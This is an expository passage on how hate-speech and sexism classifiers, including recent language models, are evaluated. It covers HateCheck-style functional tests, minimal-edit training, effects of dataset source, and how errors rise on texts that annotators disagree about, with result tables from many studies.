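Researchers can also write the messages from scratch, which gives them full control over the wording. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues did this for *HateCheck* (2020), a collection of 3,728 short English texts for testing hate speech classifiers. They took the idea from software testing, where programmers check one function of a program at a time. They chose 29 tests, each a set of texts with one feature in common, after reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 NGO workers. Eighteen of the tests contain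 hateful texts, and the other 11 contain harmless texts that resemble hateful ones.

Many of the texts come from templates with a gap for the name of a group: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims or immigrants. Hate speech here means abuse that targets a protected group, or its members for belonging to it. People validated the labels.

The harmless tests keep a feature that often goes with hate and change what it does in the sentence.

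| Hateful text | Harmless counterpart | What the classifier has to recognize |
|---|---|---|
| A slur against a group | The same kind of slur, reclaimed by a member of the group | The speaker's attitude |
| A statement of hatred for a group | A reply that quotes the statement and condemns it | The words around the quotation |
| A hateful claim | The same kind of claim, negated | The negation |
| Swearing at a group | Swearing about something unrelated | What the swearing is about |
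| Abuse of a protected group | Abuse of an object or an individual | The target |

A classifier that flags every text containing a certain slur would get all the hateful uses right and all the reclaimed ones wrong, so each test needs its own score.

Some of these comparisons are stricter than others. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) counts 2,046 pairs in which one text is a variation on another. In 600 of them, the variation reverses the label, as a minimal edit does. The comparison of slurs with reclaimed slurs is looser because the 81 templates for reclaimed slurs cover only some of the groups, so a difference in accuracy between these two tests could partly be a difference between groups.

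### From the first classifiers to those of 2026

Röttger and colleagues tested four classifiers on HateCheck, including fine-tuned BERT models and Perspective. Perspective had fewer weaknesses than the BERT models but still did badly on reclaimed slurs, negated hate and counter-speech (replies that oppose hate). *Learning from the Worst* (2020), by Vidgen and colleagues, describes classifiers trained over several rounds on examples that people wrote to fool the previous version. The first version was 60% accurate on HateCheck. The second correctly labeled 91% of the hateful texts but only 67% of the harmless ones. Later versions beat all four classifiers that Röttger and colleagues tested.

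Those scores are now out of date, but one of the failures persisted. Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025) tested three small open models in *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*. The best, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, reached a macro-F1 of 0.85 but misclassified 94% of the texts that quote hate to condemn it. When the prompt included a definition of hate speech that listed exceptions, rather than no definition, Mistral misclassified fewer of the misleading harmless texts (23%, down from 35%) but more of the hateful texts with altered spelling (29%, up from 21%).

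Larger models have the same weakness in other languages. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), the first of several successors to *HateCheck*, covers ten more languages. *SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) tested models on Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese, and on four languages of Singapore from an earlier suite. OpenAI's o3 did best, with an F1 between 0.80 and 0.89 in each of the eight languages. Across models without extra training, scores were lowest on texts that quote or refer to hate to oppose it, and negated hate was also difficult.

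Recent models have largely overcome the problem in English. Wang and Song queried four models in September 2026 and measured a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on hateful and harmless texts) of 0.953–0.966. MiniMax M3.1 Flash, the lowest-scoring model, misclassified 27 of the 173 texts that quote hate to challenge it, or 16%. The four models all misclassified the same 26 texts, but 24 of these abuse individuals or unprotected targets, which *HateCheck* defines as harmless and the models classified as hateful, so the errors reflect a different definition of hate rather than a failure to understand the text. Some of the progress may also come from memorization, since *HateCheck* has been public since 2020, and Melis and colleagues already suspected that Llama 3 was trained on it.

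### Changing only the target

Wang and Song also used the templates to hold the wording fixed while changing the target. Of the templates, 421 exist in identical form for all seven groups, 325 of them hateful and 96 harmless. For each group they calculated an excess error rate:

excess = average over templates of (error for this group − mean error for the other six groups)

With errors coded as 1 and correct outputs as 0, a linear probability model with a separate intercept for each template gives exactly the same number as the test. The test is therefore a regression on data in which the group is unrelated to the wording.

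Hy4 Preview missed 30 of the 325 hateful statements about women, or 9%, compared with about 1% of the same statements about the other groups. DeepSeek Flash's miss rate was 4.4 percentage points higher for women than for the other groups, and the gap was below 2 points for the other two models. Many of the missed statements were explicit. Hy4 passed "I really can't stand women like you" with the explanation that the sentence expressed dislike of one individual, but classified the same sentence about trans people as an attack on a group. A model's stated reasons may not be what produced its label. In an error regression, this would be an interaction between phrasing and target, which a regression with only separate coefficients for phrasing and target would not capture.

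Adding *HateCheck*'s definition to the prompt did not clearly help, although the definition lists sex as a protected characteristic. Hy4's excess for women fell from 8.3 to 6.7 points, a change within the margin of error. Its excess for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points, because the definition doesn't list immigration status and the model applied the list literally.

### Reclaimed slurs outside the templates

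Templates are a poor way to test reclaimed slurs, whose meaning depends on who is speaking and to whom. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) used 300 texts, each containing one of three slurs. About half came from Twitter, and most of the others came from the dataset of *Learning from the Worst*. At least five members of the affected community judged each text, assuming its author was also a member.

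Chance and Chang compared these judgments with the output of eight systems, four general language models and four moderation models. Agreement ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, measured by a kappa for which 0 is chance level. Reclaimed uses made up 59% of the texts, so a program that always answered "reclaimed" would have been more accurate than nearly all the systems. WildGuard, one of the moderation models, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful.

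Most of these systems date from 2024, so the gap between their results and Wang and Song's doesn't show how much harder natural text is. Some also couldn't report whether a slur was derogatory. WildGuard reports only whether a request is harmful, and Chance and Chang counted a "yes" as a judgment that the slur was derogatory. But the errors run in the same direction as those found by Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) in *Lost in Moderation*, who sent five million queries to five commercial moderation services. All five flagged too much counter-speech and too many reclaimed slurs, and missed too much implicit hate.

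### Training with minimal edits

Developers can also train a classifier on minimally edited messages. The 2021 sexism study found that this helped on edited test messages. In *How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?*, Sen, Samory and colleagues (2021) examined whether it also helps on ordinary messages from a new source, and why.

They trained BERT with and without edited messages, keeping the total number of messages the same. For sexism, they reused the crowdworkers' edits from the 2021 study, which made up a quarter of the training data. For hate speech, they used experts' edits from *Learning from the Worst*, which made up half. All the test messages were unedited.

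| Classifier | Test messages | Macro-F1 without edits | Macro-F1 with edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexism | Same source as training | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Sexism | New source | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Hate speech | Same source as training | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Hate speech | New source | 0.63 | 0.66 |

Training with edits lowered the scores on familiar data and raised them on new data, as expected if the classifiers had stopped relying on quirks of the original dataset. To check this, Sen and colleagues looked at the 20 most influential words in logistic regression classifiers, since the influence of single words on BERT is harder to measure. The most influential words for detecting sexism included "football" when the classifier was trained without edits. Training with edits made such accidental words rarer and words for women and men more common.

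Sen and colleagues count gendered words as a core feature of sexism, but most messages that mention women aren't sexist. A classifier trained on their edits may learn to treat the gendered word itself as the sign of sexism. One of their edits replaces "Females" with "AI" in "Females should not commentate on sport", so only the gendered word distinguishes the sexist version from the harmless one. About 79% of the sexism edits add or remove a gendered word. An edit that keeps the word "women" and changes the claim about them would train the classifier not to rely on the word.

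Their 2022 study, *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, measured the consequences by testing the classifiers on *HateCheck* and on tweets that contain gendered words (for sexism) or names of identity groups (for hate speech). For the sexism classifiers, it used only the *HateCheck* texts with gendered words, 373 hateful and 136 harmless.

| BERT classifier and test | False positive rate, without → with edits | False negative rate, without → with edits |
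|---|---|---|
| Sexism, tweets | 0.16 → 0.37 | 0.64 → 0.33 |
| Sexism, *HateCheck* | 0.32 → 0.49 | 0.57 → 0.41 |
| Hate speech, tweets | 0.36 → 0.43 | 0.44 → 0.24 |
| Hate speech, *HateCheck* | 0.24 → 0.08 | 0.35 → 0.13 |

On the tweets, training with edits more than doubled the share of harmless messages the sexism classifier flagged. It also halved the share of sexist messages it missed, and macro-F1 rose from 0.57 to 0.65. Whether this is an improvement depends on which error is worse. A regression that pooled the two kinds of error would show a modest gain in accuracy but not the increase in false positives.

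The *HateCheck* results for sexism are less encouraging. The classifier trained with edits flagged 16 points more of the hateful texts than the one trained without them, and 17 points more of the harmless texts. It was apparently more likely to flag any text with a gendered word, but no better at distinguishing hateful texts from harmless ones. On the tweets, the increases were 31 and 21 points, which could reflect greater ability to distinguish the two, a lower effective threshold or both. An analyst could separate these explanations by lowering the threshold of the classifier trained without edits until both classifiers flag the same share of messages, and then comparing their errors.

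The hate speech classifier was the exception because it made fewer false positives and fewer false negatives on *HateCheck*. The edits in its training data were more varied than the sexism edits. About 55% changed emotive words and only 23% changed words for identity groups. Some made harmless messages hateful, whereas the sexism edits only made sexist messages harmless. After training on these edits, the classifier stopped flagging statements such as "I absolutely adore Muslims". In a further experiment, BERT had the highest false positive rates on *HateCheck* when all the edits in its training data changed gendered or identity words. The harm therefore seems to come from training on too many edits of one kind rather than from minimal edits themselves.

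### Using a regression and a controlled test together

A regression describes messages as people wrote them and can compare several features at once, such as whether incivility or the source of a message is associated with the larger difference in errors. A controlled test isolates one feature, but its designers decide how often that feature occurs. In *HateCheck*, 173 of the 1,165 harmless texts (15%) quote hate to challenge it. MiniMax's 27 errors on these texts add 2.3 percentage points to its false positive rate. If only 1% of the harmless posts on a platform contained such quotations, the same error rate on them would add 0.16 points. Finding the real share requires representative samples of posts, such as those *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) uses to evaluate GPT-5.1 and other classifiers.

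Test suites also leave out contested messages almost by design. For *SEAHateCheck*, three native speakers judged each of 16,415 texts. Ng and colleagues kept a text only if all three chose the intended label and judged the text natural and independent of context. This makes the reference labels reliable, but a high score doesn't show how well a classifier handles messages that people disagree about.

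Passing a test is weaker evidence about a classifier than failing it. *Learning from the Worst* notes that good results on *HateCheck* show that a classifier lacks particular weaknesses, not that it is strong in general. In *Checking HateCheck*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2022) found that classifiers trained on *HateCheck* texts overfitted to the suite and did worse on ordinary hate speech data.

The two methods work best in sequence, as one of Wang and Song's results shows. GLM-5.3-Flash wrongly flagged 10.4% of *HateCheck*'s harmless statements about Black people, and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. A regression with the group as its only predictor would give an odds ratio of at least 3.1, which suggests that mentioning Black people triggers the error. Swapping the group within otherwise identical sentences tests this explanation. The gap shrinks to 3.6 percentage points (interval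 0.2 to 7.8), so about half of the original gap or more has another cause.

That cause is mainly phrasing. Of the 13 false positives, 8 contained reclaimed slurs, which *HateCheck* includes for only some groups. Adding a column for reclaimed slurs to the regression should therefore lower the coefficient for Black people. The analyst could also replace the slur in each of the 8 texts with the group's ordinary name. If GLM still flags the edited texts, the slur was not the cause, and the new column's coefficient reflects some other feature of these texts.

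## Dataset origin: what a source coefficient contains

The content and phrasing columns describe the message itself, while the source column only records which dataset the message came from. The source coefficient therefore includes the effect of every difference between the datasets that no other column covers. In the 2021 sexism regression, BERT made more errors on tweets from the benevolent source than on those from callme, the reference category. The positive tone of benevolent sexism is one possible reason, but datasets can differ in at least six respects, each of which can make errors more or less common.

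| Difference between sources | How it can raise errors | How it can lower errors |
|---|---|---|
| Collection method | A keyword search returns harmless messages that share words with harmful ones | The search words occur mostly in harmful messages and give them away |
| Platform and period | The slang or the news of the day is unlike the training data | The same platform supplied most of the training data |
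| Topic | The classifier has learned to link a harmless topic with harm | Harmful and harmless messages have different topics |
| Definition of harm | Annotators followed a different rule from the one the classifier learned | The definition covers only explicit abuse |
| Share of harmful messages | The class that the classifier gets wrong more often is common | That class is rare |
| Annotators | Careless labels turn correct outputs into errors | Annotators have the same habits as those who labeled the training data |

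Sources can differ in error rate simply because they contain different shares of harmful messages. Suppose a classifier misses 40% of harmful messages and flags 10% of harmless ones, whatever their source. It errs on 13% of messages in a source where 10% are harmful, and on 28% in a source where 60% are. The odds ratio between the sources is 2.6, although neither has harder messages. Adding the reference label to the regression removes this part of the source coefficient, because the error rates within each class are the same in both sources.

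### One codebook for five sources

Three of the five sources in the sexism study come from one project. In 2016 Waseem and Hovy published a dataset of tweets they collected over two months by keyword search. The tweets they labeled sexist became the hostile source, and those they labeled neither sexist nor racist became the "other" source. A year later Jha and Mamidi extended the dataset with tweets containing phrases and hashtags typical of benevolent sexism. The callme tweets cover a much longer period, from 2008 to 2019.

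Under the older labels, every benevolent and hostile tweet was sexist and no "other" tweet was, so a regression could not determine whether errors came from a difficult source or a difficult class. Samory and colleagues separated source from label by having one pool of annotators relabel samples with one codebook. Under the new labels, only 27% of the benevolent tweets and 41% of the hostile tweets were sexist, compared with 1% of the "other" tweets and 60% of the callme tweets. The benevolent and hostile figures fell partly because the older labels often confused incivility with sexism. About half of the uncivil tweets in the hostile source were not sexist under the new labels.

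The older labels also made sexism look easy to detect. A rule that flags every tweet with a gendered word reached a macro-F1 of 0.73 on them, because the sexist and non-sexist tweets had different topics. Such shortcuts remained under the new labels. In a logistic regression trained on them, the third-strongest sign of sexism was "rt", which marks a retweet, and the third-strongest sign that a tweet was not sexist was the TV host's name, "Kat". The older labels counted insults to the host as sexist, so under those labels her name may well have been a sign of sexism.

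Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, found that over 70% of the sexist tweets in Waseem and Hovy's dataset come from two accounts, so a coefficient for the hostile source may partly reflect how two people write. Many of the sexist tweets are about female football commentators, and few harmless tweets mention sport. Wiegand and colleagues trained FastText, a simple word-based classifier, on the dataset and ran it on 500 other tweets that mention football or sport. It flagged 70% of them, although at most 5% were abusive. The same topic words had helped the classifier on Waseem and Hovy's dataset, where removing 25 of them lowered F1 from 0.80 to 0.75.

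Every classifier in the sexism study had difficulty with the psychological scale statements. Even when Samory and colleagues trained classifiers on these statements, the best F1 was 0.72, compared with over 0.90 on the benevolent, hostile and "other" tweets. A shortage of examples may explain the low score, since balancing the classes leaves at most 456 of the 764 statements. Unfamiliar phrasing can't explain it, because these classifiers had learned from statements phrased in the same way.

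Samory and colleagues' best BERT scored 0.63 on the scale statements. They call this an out-of-domain result, but they also describe its training mixture as including scale statements. A classifier trained without them might score lower. The definition of sexism also affected performance. A logistic regression trained on the older labels reached only 0.42, lower than every logistic regression trained on the new labels.

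### Training on one dataset and testing on another

Wiegand and colleagues compared six datasets of abusive language. Three began as random samples, to which their creators added abusive posts, for example from users Wikipedia had blocked for personal attacks. For the other three, the creators chose topics or keywords that attract abuse. Wiegand and colleagues trained a FastText classifier on each dataset and tested it on all six. The last column below averages the scores of the five classifiers trained on the other datasets.

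| Dataset | Sampling | Abusive posts | Abusive posts with an explicit word | F1, trained on the same dataset | F1, trained on another |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle (Wikipedia) | random, boosted | 10% | 77% | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| Founta (Twitter) | random, boosted | 14% | 76% | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| Razavi (mixed) | random, boosted | 32% | 65% | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Warner (mixed) | by topic | 14% | 51% | 0.72 | 0.62 |
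| Waseem (Twitter) | by topic | 35% | 44% | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Kumar (Facebook) | by topic | 58% | 33% | 0.70 | 0.58 |

In the fifth column, the Waseem dataset looks considerably easier than the Warner dataset, but classifiers trained on other data perform equally well on both. A source coefficient therefore depends on the classifier as well as the source. An error regression for a classifier trained on all six datasets could give Waseem a favorable coefficient that would disappear for a classifier trained on other data.

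The sexism data show a similar drop. The BERT model that Sen and colleagues trained without edits fell from an F1 of 0.82 for the sexist class to 0.42 on a new source, the English part of the EXIST dataset. The review *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* concluded that researchers had severely overestimated how well hate speech classifiers generalize, because they had mostly tested them on familiar datasets.

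Wiegand and colleagues' six datasets differ in platform as well as sampling, so the table can't show which matters more. Razo and Kübler (2020), in *Investigating Sampling Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, applied both sampling methods to the same two collections, one from Wikipedia and one from the Civil Comments platform. They drew three samples of 20,000 posts for each combination of method and collection, then trained and tested a support vector machine within each sample.

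| F1 for abusive posts | Random sample | Sample by topic |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| Civil Comments | 0.34 | 0.29 |

Sampling by topic lowered F1 by 0.14 in one collection and 0.05 in the other, while F1 differed by 0.32 between the collections for random samples. Razo and Kübler conclude that where the text comes from matters more than how researchers sample it. However, their two collections also differ in topics and in how annotators' ratings became labels, so their "source" still combines several causes.

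Razo and Kübler also cast doubt on how Wiegand and colleagues measured explicit abuse. Wiegand and colleagues had counted posts containing at least one word from an automatically extended list of abusive words, but 91% of abusive Wikipedia comments and 77% of harmless ones contained such a word. With a shorter list checked by three people, the figures were 64% and 15%, and the share of explicit abuse was nearly the same under both sampling methods.

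Fortuna, Soler-Company and Wanner (2021) modelled which properties of datasets and classifiers predict a classifier's success on a new dataset. They trained four kinds of classifier, from support vector machines to BERT, on nine datasets, after merging similar labels such as sexism and misogyny. The most important predictors were the kind of classifier, its score on its own dataset and the kind of harm. Labels such as "toxic" and "offensive" transferred better than "hate speech", perhaps because particular words more often indicate them.

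Wiegand and colleagues' results mostly support the second predictor. Across their six datasets, a classifier's F1 on its own dataset has a rank correlation of 0.83 with its average F1 on the others, though the Waseem dataset is one of the exceptions. But a study of nine datasets has only nine values of any dataset property, however many classifiers it trains.

### Large language models across datasets

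A prompted model needs no training on any source, but its accuracy still varies between sources. *xList-Hate* (Girón, Miralles and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open language models and four encoders on five hate speech datasets. It reports the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen hateful text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Chance level is 0.5, and the AUC doesn't depend on a threshold or on the share of hateful texts. The table compares a prompted version of Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 with Gemma 3 and BERT classifiers fine-tuned on Measuring Hate Speech, a large collection of social media comments.

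| AUC on | Gemma, prompted | Gemma, fine-tuned | BERT, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain (social media) | 0.61 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| Measuring Hate Speech | 0.68 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Stormfront (a white supremacist forum) | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| ETHOS (social media) | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| *HateCheck* | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.66 |

*HateCheck* is the easiest dataset for the prompted Gemma and the hardest for BERT. The prompted Gemma scores barely above chance on HateXplain but does well on it after learning from a different dataset, so mislabeled posts in HateXplain can't be the main problem. One possible explanation is that the prompted Gemma applies too broad a definition of hate speech and flags offensive posts, which HateXplain labels separately and Girón and colleagues count as harmless.

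Fine-tuned language models usually lose less performance than encoders when tested on a dataset they weren't trained on. Depending on the training dataset, BERT's AUC fell by an average of 0.13 to 0.18 on other datasets, and Gemma's by 0.02 to 0.09. But a large model can still perform poorly on a new dataset. A 24-billion-parameter Mistral model fine-tuned on HateXplain scored 0.92 on that dataset and 0.52 on *HateCheck*. The same model fine-tuned on Measuring Hate Speech scored 0.97 on *HateCheck*.

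The training method can matter too. *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets* (2025) compared fully fine-tuning NV-Embed, a language model that turns texts into embeddings, with training only a small classifier on top of it. Training only the classifier lowered performance by less than 2 percentage points on the training dataset and by up to 7 on others.

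Differences between sources remain even when the training data is synthetic. A DeBERTa encoder trained on the synthetic posts of *PersonaHate* (2026) reached an F1 of 0.71 on the HateXplain benchmark and 0.90 on HateBenchSet, which uses a different labeling scheme.

*On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2026) measured how much a mismatch in definitions matters. The study asked nine language models to explain in their own words what makes a text toxic, then measured each explanation's similarity to the definition behind each of six datasets. Models whose explanation was closer to a dataset's definition tended to label that dataset more accurately, with a partial correlation of 0.41 after controlling for the dataset. Definitions and examples in the prompt, along with automatic prompt tuning, corrected only 34.8% of the errors that the models made without them.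 All nine models date from 2023 to 2025, and newer ones may follow definitions more closely.

### Separating the bundled causes

Relabeling every source with one codebook and one pool of annotators removes the effects of the original definitions and annotators from the source coefficient. The coefficient still includes the effects of collection method, platform, period, topic and the share of harmful messages. The codebook may also suit some sources better than others. For example, a codebook built from psychological scales fits statements from those scales best.

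An analyst can equalize the share of harmful messages across datasets by sampling. Melis and colleagues drew 3,901 texts from each of two datasets so that each sample matched *HateCheck* in size and in its 68% share of hateful texts. Alternatively, the analyst can keep all the data and report errors separately for harmful and harmless messages.

A study of offensive language illustrates how ignoring the share can lead to a wrong explanation. In *The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection*, Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a multilingual BERT on OLID, an English dataset, and tested it on MLMA, which has posts in English, French and Arabic. Macro-F1 fell from 0.795 on OLID to 0.431 on MLMA's English posts, 0.366 on the French and 0.254 on the Arabic. Ren and colleagues call the 0.364 drop on the English posts the dataset effect, because the language doesn't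 change, and attribute it mainly to different annotation standards.

The share of offensive messages could account for about half of this drop. Offensive messages make up about a third of OLID and 88% of the English test posts from MLMA. On OLID, the classifier catches 67.9% of offensive messages, and its macro-F1 implies that it correctly passes about 90% of harmless ones. At the same rates, it would miss 283 offensive posts and correctly pass only 106 harmless ones in 1,000 English posts from MLMA. The F1 for harmless posts would be 0.42 and the macro-F1 0.61, a drop of 0.185. An error regression that includes the reference label would not count this part of the drop as an effect of the source.

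Topics are harder to equalize, but the same word list can be used to select messages from every source. Razo and Kübler drew their topic samples this way, using words such as "immigration" and "feminism". The gap in F1 between their two collections was 0.32 for random samples and 0.23 for topic samples. Differences in topic may therefore explain some of the gap, although posts that contain the same word can still discuss different things. Wiegand and colleagues suggest weakening misleading links between topic words and labels in the training data by adding randomly chosen posts that contain those words, such as harmless tweets about football.

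Leaving one source out of the training data at a time measures how much a classifier benefits from having trained on the source it is tested on. The analyst trains on four sources, tests on the fifth, and compares the errors with those of a classifier trained on all five, keeping the amount of training data the same. In a similar comparison from Girón and colleagues' results, Gemma's AUC on HateXplain was 0.92 after training on that dataset and 0.84 after training on either of two others, a benefit of about 0.08. The BERT in the sexism regression was trained on every source, so its source coefficients can't show how it would perform on a new one.

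Girón and colleagues' own method can isolate the effect of how a dataset defines hate speech. A language model answers ten yes-or-no questions about each text, for example whether it targets a protected group or contains a slur. A decision tree then learns from one dataset which answers add up to hate speech. The answers for a text stay the same whichever dataset the tree learned from, so only the decision rule changes. With Gemma answering the questions, using a rule from another dataset lowered the AUC by 0.02 to 0.04 in five of six comparisons, and by 0.11 when the rule from Stormfront was applied to Measuring Hate Speech. Differences in definition that the ten questions capture thus seem to have a fairly small effect on AUC, but the trees can't capture differences that the questions leave out.

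### Fixed or random source effects

A fixed effect gives each source its own coefficient relative to the reference category. It is useful for comparing these particular sources, or for keeping differences between them from distorting the other coefficients. A random effect treats the sources as draws from a larger population. As with random intercepts for messages, each source gets its own baseline, and the regression estimates σ, the standard deviation of these baselines in log-odds. A random effect is useful when there are many sources and the analyst wants to know how much sources vary or what to expect from a new one. Casanova and colleagues use both kinds in a regression on whether six of their language models labeled each text correctly, with random intercepts for the many texts and fixed effects for the four domains (social media, gaming, news and forums).

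A regression with fixed effects for sources cannot separately estimate the effect of a property that is constant within a source, such as keyword sampling. The coefficients for types of sexism have the same limitation. A regression with random effects for sources can estimate it, but only by comparing a handful of sources. Both kinds of regression also assume that the other coefficients are the same for every source. If civil phrasing causes errors on Twitter but not in scale statements, the regression needs an interaction between phrasing and source. In the sexism data, many combinations of phrasing and source would have almost no messages, since the "other" source has only 8 sexist messages.

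Five sources are too few to estimate σ well. Suppose the error rates in five sources are known exactly and center on 20%, and their log-odds have a standard deviation of 0.5. If the log-odds are random draws from a normal distribution, the 95% interval for σ runs from 0.30 to 1.44, and the 95% prediction interval for the error rate in a sixth source runs from 5% to 53%. More messages from the same five sources would not narrow the prediction interval. With 50 sources of the same center and spread, it would run from 8% to 41%, and most of its width would come from real variation between sources.

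Even these intervals are too narrow for the sexism study, because its sources were not chosen at random. Four of the five come from Twitter, and three of those originate in Waseem and Hovy's project. The regression can support the claim that BERT had more trouble with the benevolent tweets than with the callme tweets, but it can't support claims about datasets of benevolent sexism in general, because the study includes only one.

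## Annotator agreement: accuracy on clear and contested messages

Unlike content, phrasing and source, annotator agreement describes how people reacted to a message. In the 2021 sexism regression, BERT was right more often when more annotators agreed on the label, but the paper doesn't give the size of the effect. Other studies report how much accuracy falls as annotators disagree more, or publish enough counts to calculate it.

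### Offensive tweets sorted by agreement

Leonardelli, Menini and colleagues (2021), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, built a dataset for this purpose. Five American crowdworkers judged each of 10,753 tweets about Covid-19, the US presidential election and Black Lives Matter as offensive or not. To avoid mistaking careless work for disagreement, the researchers put a tweet with a known answer into every batch of five and discarded the batch if the worker got that tweet wrong.

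Contested tweets are scarce in a random sample. Leonardelli and colleagues estimate that only about 12% of the tweets they collected would get a three-to-two vote. To include more of them, they first labelled the tweets with five BERT classifiers, each trained on a slightly different version of an older dataset. They then sent the crowdworkers equal numbers of tweets on which the classifiers had voted five to zero, four to one and three to two. The crowdworkers were unanimous on 42% of the tweets in the resulting dataset and split three to two on 28%.

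The researchers then trained new BERT classifiers on tweets from particular agreement levels. Each level supplied 900 training tweets, split evenly between offensive and harmless tweets and evenly among the three topics. The table gives the F1 scores.

| Training tweets | Tested on 5–0 votes | Tested on 4–1 votes | Tested on 3–2 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 with 5–0 votes | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
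| 1,800 with 5–0 or 4–1 votes | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| 900 with 3–2 votes | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.57 |

BERT was only slightly better than chance on contested tweets, since random guessing would score about 0.5 when the classes are equally common. Training on contested tweets hardly improved the classifier's performance on them and made it much worse on clear ones. Replacing the contested labels with random ones lowered the average F1 on all the test tweets from 0.64 to 0.51, so the contested labels still contained some information.

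When classes are the same size, F1 is usually close to accuracy. If the two were equal, the first dissenting annotator would multiply the best classifier's odds of an error by about 1.9, and the second by about 2.5. An error regression that treats agreement as a numeric variable would estimate a factor of roughly 2.1 for each. This distortion is much smaller than in the constructed example where only the second dissenter mattered.

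BERT classifiers were used in choosing the dataset's tweets, so it contains unusually many that are difficult for them, which could distort the comparison. A second test, on tweets from OffensEval 2020, a competition in detecting offensive language, avoids this problem. Leonardelli and colleagues collected five new votes on each of 1,173 tweets and rescored 81 of the competition entries. The average F1 was 0.92 on unanimous tweets, 0.82 on four-to-one votes and 0.66 on three-to-two votes. Class balance could account for part of this fall, since 15% of the unanimous tweets were offensive, compared with 52% of the contested ones, but it can't explain the similar fall in the first test. Only 10% of the OffensEval tweets were contested, which helps to explain why most entries had scored above 0.90 in the competition.

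These scores are of historical interest because the classifiers date from 2020 and 2021, but BERT shows much the same weakness on other data. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) reports an accuracy of about 80% on HateXplain posts whose annotators agreed and about 58% on posts whose annotators disagreed, which makes the odds of an error 2.9 times as high on the contested posts. Accuracy also fell by 22 percentage points on contested posts for a BERT trained on the spread of votes instead of the majority label, and by 28 points for one with a separate output for each annotator.

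### Unanimous language models on Korean comments

In *LLM-C3MOD*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2025) tested a moderation system that combines language models with human moderators from outside Korea. From KOLD, a dataset of Korean news and YouTube comments, they hand-picked 171 comments that are hard to judge without knowing Korean history, politics or internet jokes. OpenAI's GPT-4o searched the web and wrote a note explaining the references in each comment. Three copies of GPT-4o then read each comment with its note and voted on whether the comment was offensive. If they disagreed, the comment went to the human moderators.

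The three copies agreed on 143 comments and were wrong on 31 of them. Three Korean annotators originally labeled each comment, and Park and colleagues checked whether the errors were more common on comments where the annotators had disagreed.

| Korean annotators | GPT-4o correct | GPT-4o incorrect | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 91 | 14 | 13% |
| Split two to one | 21 | 17 | 45% |

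They used a chi-square test, which compares the counts with those expected if annotator agreement made no difference. The overall error rate is 31 in 143, or 21.7%. At that rate, GPT-4o would make 22.8 errors on the 105 clear comments and 8.2 on the 38 contested ones, but it made 14 and 17. The test squares the gap between the actual and expected count in each of the four cells, divides by the expected count and adds up the results:

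8.76² × (1/22.8 + 1/8.2 + 1/82.2 + 1/29.8) = 16.2

Chance alone would produce a value this large about 6 times in 100,000. The chi-square value grows with the number of comments, so it is a poor measure of how much agreement matters. The odds ratio is a better one:

(17 / 21) / (14 / 91) = 5.3

The 95% interval runs from 2.2 to 12.3, so there is clearly an effect, but its size is uncertain. Unlike the agreement coefficient in the sexism regression, the estimate of 5.3 isn't adjusted for content or phrasing, so other features of the contested comments could explain part of it.

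The table also leaves out the 28 comments on which the copies of GPT-4o disagreed. Each copy was right on only 43–61% of these, and Park and colleagues don't report how often the Korean annotators had disagreed about them. If the annotators had disagreed about most of them, the odds ratio for all 171 comments would probably be higher. Nearly half of the errors (14 of 31) were on comments that all three annotators had labeled the same way.

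Experts also match the majority less often on contested messages. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann et al., 2026), an expert relabeled 120 German TikTok comments for hostility to immigrants without seeing the crowdworkers' votes. The expert's label matched the majority on 78 of 81 unanimous comments (96%) and 28 of 39 split ones (72%), an odds ratio of about 10 (interval 2.7 to 39). A regression of a classifier's errors is therefore likely to show an agreement effect even if the classifier is as good as an expert.

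### Thirteen language models on political texts

The most detailed evidence on recent models comes from political science. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, took one yes-or-no question from each of 14 published studies, such as whether a text is about gun control or uses moral rhetoric, and drew 100 texts per question. Thirteen language models and the three researchers answered independently, using the same instructions. Nobody labeled the texts for hate, sexism or toxicity. The results show how models behave when people disagree about a label, but accuracy may fall by a different amount on harmful messages.

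Nakamura and colleagues use a leave-one-human-out design, which does not assume that any coder is right. They hold out one of the three coders and count a text as clear if the other two give the same answer, and as contested if they don't. They then compare the models' answers with the held-out coder's, which plays no part in deciding whether the text is contested. The researchers do this for each coder in turn and average the results.

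| Tasks | Agreement with the held-out coder, clear texts | Contested texts | Odds ratio for a mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with higher agreement among humans | 0.89 | 0.66 | 4.2 |
| Seven with lower agreement among humans | 0.81 | 0.65 | 2.3 |

These are averages over all 13 models, which range from the small Mistral 7B to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Accuracy also falls for the two frontier models.

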